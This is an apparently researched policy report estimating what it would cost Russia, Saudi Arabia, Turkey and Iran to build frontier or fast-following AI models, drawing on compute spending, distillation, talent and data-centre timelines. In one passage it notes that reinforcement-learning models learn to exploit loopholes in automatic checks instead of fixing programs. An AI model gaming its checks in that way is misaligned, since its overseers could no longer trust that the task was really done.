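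Safety concerns could have the same effect as a shortage. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after incidents involving its agents. A pause delays a training run, but the developer still has to pay rent on the computers. If a pause stopped growth in spending for three months, and growth then resumed at fourfold a year, the bill in the third quarter of 2027 would be $113 billion, or 59% of Russia's military expenditure, instead of $160 billion (arithmetic). A longer pause across the whole industry would help a latecomer more, provided the latecomer did not stop training too.

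### Competing on less than the leaders spend

A more serious objection is that a competitor may not need to spend as much as Anthropic does. The best example is Anthropic itself, which spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and still produced models good enough to overtake OpenAI in revenue. In 2025 xAI carried out the largest known training run, yet at the end of that year it had less than half of OpenAI's computing capacity.

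Needing less money than the leaders lowers the projected cost but doesn't change how fast it grows. When the leaders' spending triples every year, a competitor that needs only 40% of it will be spending what they spend now in about ten months. Anthropic also didn't keep its spending at the lower level. On current figures, its compute spending in 2026 will be about 58% of OpenAI's, although some of the increase went to serving customers rather than training.

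Suppose, generously, that a state could compete using 40% of Anthropic's research compute and needed no customers. It would pay about $11 billion a year today, before salaries. That is 6% of Russia's military expenditure, 13% of Saudi Arabia's and 36% of Turkey's, but more than all of Iran's. If the cost tripled over the next year, it would reach $32 billion, or 17% of Russia's military expenditure, 38% of Saudi Arabia's and 107% of Turkey's. Russia could probably keep paying for another year or two if it cut deeply elsewhere. Saudi Arabia would soon have to draw on its investment fund, and Turkey would have to drop out within the first year.

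## The view that catching up is much cheaper than leading

A developer with 40% of Anthropic's research budget would still have to invent most of what it built. A fast follower may need far less money, because it copies what the leaders showed to work some months earlier. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have published their R&D compute spending, spent about 1/35 and 1/23 as much as OpenAI (own calculation). Z.ai's $216 million, the larger of the two bills, is about 3% of Iran's yearly military expenditure.

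### Where the savings come from

The largest saving should be on experiments, since a leader spends much of its R&D compute finding out what works. A newcomer can learn some of this from papers, industry rumour, or the behaviour of released models. Even knowing that something can be done helps, because a research team then knows where to look.

AI developers quickly adopt each other's published methods. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, one of the year's strongest open-weight models. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 uses a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek-V2 and improves on a method from DeepSeek-V3 for spreading work across the model. Developers that trail Moonshot borrow from it in turn. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for the South Korean government's "sovereign" AI project. Its developers chose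 64 attention heads, a basic design choice, partly because of results that Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.

A follower can also start from another developer's finished model. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, also American, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, works even when the stronger model is closed, because the follower needs only its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of doing this on an industrial scale through thousands of unauthorised accounts, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude in MiniMax's campaign alone. As a competitor,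 Anthropic has an interest in the charge, but *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary on K3, gives it some outside support by noting that the model still answers to the name Claude. Denain and Wu give little weight to similar reports about Z.ai's GLM-5, because a model can also pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

Waiting also lets a follower buy better chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates how much usable computing power a 400-megawatt data centre would have with different chips. Its estimates imply that Nvidia's GB200 systems provide about 2.7 times as much usable computing power per dollar of hardware as the older H200s, though the article's prices are uncertain. A follower only a few months behind gains much less. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, it buys 14% to 26% more after four to seven months.

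### Denain and Wu's comparison

If followers skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu checked this using the prospectuses that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They used MiniMax's spending from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and Z.ai's from July 2024 to June 2025. Because developers pay for compute some months before a release, they estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models each company released over a period starting one quarter later.

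They took the FLOP for most models from Epoch AI's database and estimated a range where a company had disclosed too little. They converted FLOP to dollars with the rental formula, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and the hourly price. Each repetition used one hourly price for every model, because they reasoned that most of the uncertainty is shared across the market. Their treatment of reinforcement learning is less clear, since they assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

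| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2% (90% confidence interval 6.4% to 23.5%), though that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's bill covers only the computing it rented from other companies. If it also did research on its own machines, its true share was even lower, and further from the prediction.

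Because the data cover three companies and the margins are so wide, Denain and Wu find the evidence for cheap catch-up inconclusive. They also note that they measured spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

The share of R&D compute used for final runs is an indirect test, because a follower could use a tenth of its compute for them, as OpenAI did, and still have a far smaller bill. What Z.ai got for its money matters more. GLM-4.6, released at the end of September 2025, scores about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eight months earlier, scores about the same, and by the time GLM-4.6 came out OpenAI also had GPT-5, which scores 150. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI and got a model well behind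 the frontier, which is cheap if a state can make do with such a model.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Much of the popular belief that catching up is cheap comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund. Its December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek-V3 gave a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at $2 an hour. That figure is plausible for what it covers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* estimates that the run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $4.8 million at 35% utilisation and the same hourly price (our calculation).

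DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded staff and the purchase of the chips. Many press reports nonetheless compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. For R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 in Nature. That figure covers the post-training that turned V3 into R1, but not the cost of V3 itself.

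SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate, and the hedge fund used some of the machines for trading. Even if the servers cost half that much, they cost well over a hundred times as much as the V3 training run.

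### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably cost

Reports in late 2025 gave a similar figure for Moonshot, putting the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this figure was not official and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

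An outsider can at least estimate the pre-training. Models like Kimi consist of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. The parameters in use at any moment are the active parameters, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would again cost about $4.8 million, so the unofficial number was probably reasonable, but only for a final run.

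K3 is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters but no cost, and the later technical report puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion. If Moonshot used between the 15.5 trillion tokens of K2 and the 28.5 trillion that LLM Stats lists for GLM-5, the run would have taken 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2% to 4% of the computation behind Grok 4, and cost $16 million to $29 million. With poor utilisation and expensive chips, it could have cost $100 million. These estimates are all calculated, and they exclude Moonshot's extensive reinforcement learning. The company trained nine specialised versions of the model and merged them into one, and it created 51.2 million simulated computers for the model to work on during training and testing.

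Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, with no new pre-training run, and it roughly ties with K3 on one widely used index of benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The last large run in this family with known inputs was GLM-5's, at a calculated cost of about $11 million on the same assumptions.

Experiments cost more than final training runs. If final runs take between 12% and 23% of R&D compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, K3's total R&D compute would have cost between $70 million and $800 million (arithmetic). Even the top of that wide range is less than Anthropic spends on compute in ten days at its current rate.

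### How many months the followers trail

A follower's lag is usually measured as the time between the release of its model and that of the earliest leading model that was as good. Epoch AI found that between January 2026 and the release of K3, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

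Other testers get different answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. After K3 came out, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. If a frontier-competitive model is one that can match the leading models within a few months of their release, K3 qualifies on that estimate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro does not on CAISI's figure.

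When the leaders are moving fast, a short lag can mean a large difference in quality. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, level with GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag likewise corresponds to 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

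Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Moonshot AI admits to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best closed models. In a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

On cyber tasks, which a defence ministry would care about, the lag is a little longer. Import AI (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute used 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat wider on exercises that require a model to carry out a long attack.

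K3's cyber results are less certain because CAISI measured them with a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all on exploiting software flaws. The Decoder reports that K3 trails the American models by a wide margin on that benchmark and suggests distillation as a possible reason. That seems plausible, since leading developers block many cyber requests to their public models, which leaves fewer cyber answers for a model trained on their outputs to learn from.

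### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Some of the follower's advantage would come to anyone who waited, because training methods keep improving. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency rises about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Moonshot claims a similar improvement, saying that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier.

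The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen faster, though estimates vary widely. An Epoch AI analysis from March 2025 found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they fell by a factor of five to ten a year. These prices also reflect competition and thinner profit margins, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training.

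If methods improve threefold a year and chips by 49%, a follower four to seven months behind should pay 40% to 60% less than the leader did for the same capability. Actual followers have done much better. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it scores 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about eleven times as much computation and scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

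General progress over those months explains less than a factor of two. Distillation could account for part of the rest, since the count for K2.5 leaves out the computation used to train any stronger model it learned from. Moonshot's engineers may also be unusually good. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The gap between K2.5 and Grok 4 is far larger, at 86 times, but Grok 4 appears to have been an inefficient model, since GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the computation.

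### The price of a usable model

A state that gives up on the frontier can spend very little. In the study of Brazil and Mexico, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's costs $8 million to $14 million. The study's formula works out to about 350 H100s for 90 days or 210 for 150 days, at $33,000 per chip plus 30% for the rest of the system. Using older A100 chips would raise the cost to between $19 million and $32 million. Electricity never costs more than $0.4 million.

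*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* makes the optimistic assumption that the chips reach 55% of their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. At 35% of the ordinary peak, the 90-day run would need about 1,100 H100s and cost about $48 million (this report's calculation), just under the study's $52 million limit on what such a project could spend. The study's formulas also leave out staff, experiments and failed runs. Its totals for the two countries are almost identical even though it assumes a 16% import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico, so the figures can only be approximate.

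South Korea's state-backed models suggest that the order of magnitude is right. The developers of A.X K2 planned to use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, or about 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at an illustrative $4 an hour (arithmetic). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 15 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. That training would cost less than $2 million on rented H100s (arithmetic). Its developers report that it has the best average score on a set of Korean-language tests and roughly equals DeepSeek V4 Pro at Korean office work. That may be good enough for a ministry that wants a model for its own language and paperwork.

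### The limits of following

A follower depends on what others choose to release. Moonshot published K3's weights within days of its launch, but Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The American licensing order of June 2026 would also have stopped distillation from Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that, because distillation was so common, the followers' lag started on the day a leading model became public, so a leader could lengthen its head start by delaying release. If the leaders kept their best models for internal use, a state relying on distillation could fall years behind even if its own budget did not change.

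Catching up also gets more expensive as the gap closes. K3's technical report warns that open-weight developers have concentrated on post-training while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters, and that they will fall further behind unless they scale up pre-training too. Moonshot has done so with K3. Assuming the token range above, its training run took three to six times as much computation as K2's a year earlier, which is close to the fivefold yearly growth at the frontier.

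The companies' finances are further evidence that catching up is expensive. Moonshot, which already had more than 10 billion yuan in cash, raised about $3 billion between January and May 2026, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. It still had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing capacity. By the end of June, Z.ai had used more than 93% of the net proceeds of its January listing, much of it on research and computing. Part of this money went on serving customers, an expense a state could avoid.

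The table compares these costs with each state's military expenditure in 2025. All percentages are arithmetic.

| Cost | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable model, upper H100 estimate: $14 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Z.ai's R&D compute for a year: $216 million | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| R&D compute implied by K3, upper estimate: $800 million | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 11% |
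| Moonshot's fundraising, January to May 2026: $3 billion | 1.6% | 3.6% | 10% | 41% |

On these figures, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could each pay for a follower like Moonshot, provided they could find people with the skills Moonshot already had. Turkey would find it hardest to keep paying. By this report's calculation, the cost of Moonshot's final runs has been growing by a factor of roughly two to four a year, after allowing for cheaper computing. A $3 billion programme growing at that rate would cost $6.6 billion to $12 billion a year later, or 22% to 40% of Turkey's military expenditure.

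## The view that money does not buy the know-how

Moonshot's founders had trained language models before they started the company. A ministry trying to build a similar company would have money and, by assumption, chips, but it might have nobody with that experience. On this view, people learn frontier training mainly by doing it, and the people who know how already work for a few companies that pay them very well. A state could therefore fund a programme in full and still get a mediocre model.

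### What a frontier team has to know

A large run needs tens of thousands of chips to work in step, so a single fault can stop all of them. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, its main model of 2024, on about 16,000 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about every half hour. Engineers have to save the model's state often, find the faulty part among thousands and restart within minutes. They must also notice when the training is going wrong, for example when the model's error suddenly jumps, and decide whether to wait, return to an earlier state or change a setting.

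Data preparation gets less attention than model design, and developers tend to publish less about it. Raw web text is full of duplicates, advertising and machine-written filler. Someone has to decide what to throw away, how much computer code to mix in and which material to repeat.

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic check. An environment might give the model a faulty program and reward it when the program passes its tests. If the check has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it instead of fixing the program. A lab that is trying to catch up can skip some of this work by training on a stronger model's answers, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the lab will probably still have to build environments and run the reinforcement learning itself.

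The most valuable skill may be judging from small experiments what will work at full scale. In a simplified model, the error that training can still remove falls with the amount of computation, C:

removable error = k × C^(−a)

Suppose that method A has an exponent a of 0.05 and method B has one of 0.06, but that B does 5% worse in a test of 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $1,600 on rented H100s. The two methods perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In a run of Grok 4's size, B leaves 8% less error, and A would need about five times the computation to match it. A team that relied on the cheap test would have chosen the wrong method for an $800 million run. These exponents are invented, but Epoch AI notes that some innovations do save more computation as runs get larger, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

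Experienced teams test at several scales before they commit, which is one reason experiments take most of a developer's R&D compute. This know-how therefore costs money, but it is harder to establish whether a newcomer with money can acquire it quickly.

### xAI's fast start

xAI is the best evidence that it can. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 with a small team drawn largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its first large data centre, Colossus 1, opened in August 2024, and its Grok 3 model was close to the best available when it came out in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July, with the largest known training run to date.

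Getting that far may have cost $5 billion to $7 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's 2026 price, and The Decoder reports that the AI division of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, lost $1.56 billion in 2024. The estimate is rough because SpaceX restated its earlier accounts after buying xAI in February 2026, and its *S-1/A* shows that the AI division also includes the social network X. By our calculation, $6 billion would equal 3% of Russia's yearly military spending, 7% of Saudi Arabia's, 20% of Turkey's and 81% of Iran's.

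Staying there cost much more. The division's loss rose to $6.36 billion in 2025, and it accounted for more than half of SpaceX's $20.74 billion in capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the division's capital spending was $16.4 billion, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. That is more than half of Turkey's annual military spending.

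Grok has nonetheless fallen behind. When SpaceX's AI unit, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk conceded that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better". Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* lists launch results in which Grok 4.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on both programming tests but beat GPT-5.5 on one of them. Musk said the model was comparable to the older Opus 4.7. If he was right, his company was a release or two behind Anthropic, still far closer than any state-backed developer has come.

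In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called this "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. SpaceX now also rents capacity to Google and Reflection AI. In the third quarter, renting out capacity brought in most of the AI division's $7.6 billion of revenue, and the division made a profit of $431 million, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk dispara los ingresos de SpaceX a 14.600 millones de dólares* (2026).

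A shortage of know-how is only one possible explanation for the rental deal. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year when Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion, so Musk had spare chips and Anthropic had too few. That commercial reason would not apply to a state that wanted a model for its own ministries. Tom's Hardware offers a technical reason, that Colossus 1 is poorly suited to training because it mixes several types of chip. When chips work in step, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The article's headline overstates the problem by claiming that the site could not be used to train Grok, since xAI had trained earlier versions there. But a government that bought whatever chips it could get quickly might well end up with a similar mixture.

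Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million. GPT-5 is a better model, but its run took about an eighth of the computation, so at the same price per operation it would have cost about $60 million (arithmetic). The $430 million difference is only a rough estimate of what missing know-how costs, and OpenAI could build on years of its own research, but a state could afford to waste that much once.

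A state could not afford the same inefficiency across a whole programme. A team half as productive as Anthropic's would need twice as much research compute, which would cost about $54 billion a year at the current rate. That works out to 28% of Russia's military expenditure, 65% of Saudi Arabia's and 180% of Turkey's. xAI could make up for some inefficiency by using more chips than its rivals in a single run, but none of the four states would have more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic.

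### Meta's second attempt

Meta's disappointing Llama 4, released in April 2025, is harder to explain by a lack of money, chips or experience. Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight family in 2023 and much of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and more than OpenAI rented, although it used much of this to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, singles out Llama 4 as a case in which Meta's spending did not pay off.

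Meta responded by buying talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Press reports put the largest pay packages above $100 million. The Scale AI deal cost more than Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025 and was equivalent to nearly half of Turkey's military expenditure.

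The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the deal. In May, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily "to try to catch up". Meta used its money to rebuild a team and produce a new model within a year, but that team inherited one of the world's largest stocks of chips and did not take the lead.

Meta's trouble also suggests that a lab can lose know-how it already has. Two of the researchers behind the first Llama model, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to found Mistral AI in Paris. At xAI, half of the founding team had left by February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). *The SpaceXAI Exodus* (Wayt) reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok then left after the SpaceX takeover, some through layoffs and others for jobs at rivals, including Meta. A government would find it hard to prevent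 such losses unless it stopped its researchers from leaving the country, and then few foreigners would come.

### Falcon and Mistral

The closest state-backed case is the United Arab Emirates. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. Falcon's developers claimed that it was one of the three best language models in the world, behind GPT-4 and close to Google's PaLM 2. That claim was somewhat overstated, but Falcon was a capable model for its time.

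Later Falcon models were much smaller. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters. K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and the state-backed company G42 released in 2025, was built on a model from China's Alibaba. The Emirates' reported $148 billion of AI investment included stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

The Emirates never really tried to buy a frontier model, though people sometimes cite them as proof that oil money cannot buy one. By the usual formula, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's total. That much compute would cost about $6 million on rented H100s (arithmetic). After Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi mostly invested in data centres and in other people's models. Its government, which was wealthy and had good access to foreign researchers, may have concluded that it could not win, or simply that a stake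 in OpenAI was a better use of the money.

Mistral started with skill and much less money. Its founders included Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and the two researchers from Meta. In February 2024, ten months after starting, the company released Mistral Large, which it ranked second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could rent. Its largest funding round, in September 2025, raised €1.7 billion. CNA names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Mistral, as the companies overshadowing Grok. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no state outside the United States and China, which includes France, is credibly on the way to the frontier. A few very good researchers could get close when a leading run cost tens of millions of dollars, but they have not kept up now that it costs hundreds of millions.

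| Developer | Start | Money | Computing | First strong model | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Over $10 billion of capital spending in 2025 | 615,000 H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Grok 3, after about two years | Somewhat behind the leaders; rents out capacity |
| Meta's new division | Mid-2025 | $14.3 billion for the Scale AI stake, plus pay and chips | 996,000 H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Muse Spark, after about ten months | Still catching up in May |
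| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models from 2023 | About $148 billion on all AI investment since early 2024 | Up to 4,096 A100s for Falcon 180B | Falcon 180B, 2023 | No frontier model |
| Mistral | 2023 | €1.7 billion in its largest round | – | Mistral Large, after ten months | No longer near the front |

The computing figures for xAI and Meta are Epoch AI's median estimates. The figure for Meta's division could range from 606,000 to 1.6 million.

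These cases are weak evidence. If xAI counts as the one success among the three developers with plenty of money, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (a 95% exact binomial interval). The interval also assumes a random sample, but these developers chose to enter because they thought they had a chance. Musk and Zuckerberg could also hire people who lived an hour's drive away. No mid-sized state is yet known to have spent $20 billion a year on a frontier programme.

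Both newcomers that quickly got close to the frontier, xAI and Mistral, started with core teams who had learned the work at leading developers.

### Researchers and their pay

Few people are involved, as the 284 listed contributors to GPT-4 suggest. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and a junior researcher at DeepSeek $100,000 to $200,000. At the American rate, 500 researchers would cost $175 million a year. That is 0.1% of Russia's military expenditure, 0.6% of Turkey's and 2.4% of Iran's, but more than a fifth of the roughly $0.8 billion that Iran's science institutions receive (arithmetic). Senior people cost far more. Fifty pay packages of $100 million each would total $5 billion, or 17% of Turkey's annual military expenditure, although the employer would normally spread the payments over several years.

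Staff pay is also a minor cost in company accounts. Staff accounted for 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year, based on figures Epoch AI took from their prospectuses (arithmetic). Anthropic's staff costs are not public in a comparable form, but they must be less than its total non-compute costs, which were 30% of its 2025 expenses in the projections Epoch AI used and 42% in the later figures from Anthropic's prospectus (arithmetic). The 29% to 49% that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models is a share of development cost alone, which excludes marketing and the cost of serving customers.

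Low local prices can reduce the salary needed to attract a researcher, but not the price of chips. At the price levels implied by Russia's and Iran's research budgets, a salary of $350,000 in Russia buys roughly what $1 million would buy in the United States, and the same salary in Iran buys roughly what $1.8 million would (arithmetic). A researcher who wants to live in Moscow or Tehran could live very comfortably there on less than an American starting salary.

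Many skilled people would rather leave their own country. At the end of 2022, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year and not returned. Few of them were AI researchers, but they came from the same universities and firms. Turkey has lost at least one person at the very top of the field. Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Google made its chief AI architect in 2025, took his first degree in Ankara and his doctorate in New York. China loses researchers even though it has leading developers of its own. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and thinks better pay is part of the reason.

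Iran would struggle most to recruit abroad. Even if anyone could buy chips, sanctions would still apply to people, and an American researcher would generally need a licence to work for the Iranian state. The Gulf states can recruit most easily, because they can offer people of any nationality a pleasant life and salaries free of income tax. Abu Dhabi hired Eric Xing from Carnegie Mellon University to run its AI university. Keeping people is harder. Some of Falcon's engineers, who had come from the French company LightOn, left in 2023 to found a start-up.

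Good researchers also care about more than pay. Someone deciding between San Francisco and Riyadh will ask how many chips each experiment can use and who else works there. A new programme has no strong team to point to until it has hired several well-known people. Meta could get past this by offering a whole group a great deal of money at once, and Saudi Arabia could probably do the same. But the pool of such researchers is limited, and their employers can raise their offers too.

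### Time

Training researchers at home avoids the bidding but takes years. A student who started a doctorate in 2026 would finish around 2031, and would still not have worked on a frontier run.

Data centres are faster to build, and money does speed them up. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to The Tech Capital (2026), whereas Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building normally takes 150 days after the roof is on. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory. It also ran the site on methane turbines, allegedly without the permits it needed. An authoritarian government might find that shortcut even easier to take.

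xAI has been slower than it hoped in building at the scale of one gigawatt, three times the size of Colossus 1. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that xAI expected to build Colossus 2 in 12 months and would probably pass one gigawatt in February 2026. In Epoch AI's September ranking, the site was at about 946 megawatts. If both figures count power in the same way, the fastest builder in the industry needed at least 19 months to reach one gigawatt (arithmetic). Epoch AI gives build times of 1 to 3.6 years across all the large American sites, and forecasts for a single site can differ by almost as much. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while Quartz (2026) reports that its first two gigawatts will be completed in 2030.

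Some of the delay comes from suppliers already working at full capacity. Musk says the main limits are now power, cooling and infrastructure, as well as chips. Turbine makers wait 12 to 18 months for blades and vanes, according to Infobae, and SpaceX has started casting turbine parts itself with methods from its rocket business. A state could pay for earlier delivery, but Amazon could do the same.

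Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a state that started building a copy of the world's largest site would have about 30% of the record capacity if it finished in one year, 9% if it took two, and between 1% and 2% if it took 3.6. The trend may not last that long, but it would have to slow a great deal for a two-year project to open with close to the record capacity.

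Buying the chips early does not help if the power comes late. By Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year. At that rate, $24 billion of servers and networks would lose about $6.7 billion in value during a year in storage, far more than the salaries of all the researchers waiting to use them.

### How know-how spreads

The main reply to this view is that AI secrets do not stay secret for long. Leading developers publish less than they used to, but researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and some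 used several times less computation.

Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing. A copier that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. Leaders can also copy, and they hire from smaller developers and universities. MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, which they would not do if spillovers removed the need for research.

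Epoch AI's argument is partly encouraging for a newcomer with money, though. Epoch AI treats computing capacity as the biggest factor in who can compete, and points out that many of the field's main discoveries, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most of it. If that is right, a rich developer can produce some of the know-how itself by running experiments. A state with OpenAI's computing capacity could probably learn most of what OpenAI knows within a few years, while one with a tenth of that capacity would learn more slowly and have to rely on others for the rest.

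AI systems may soon have much of the know-how themselves. An engineer who has never run a large cluster can already ask a model to find the bug that stopped a training run, and the model will often be right. Even the people with the best access to experts are using this help heavily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records an October 2026 finding that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last, since it would multiply the value by about 4,000 in a year, but it suggests the researchers find the agents worth using.

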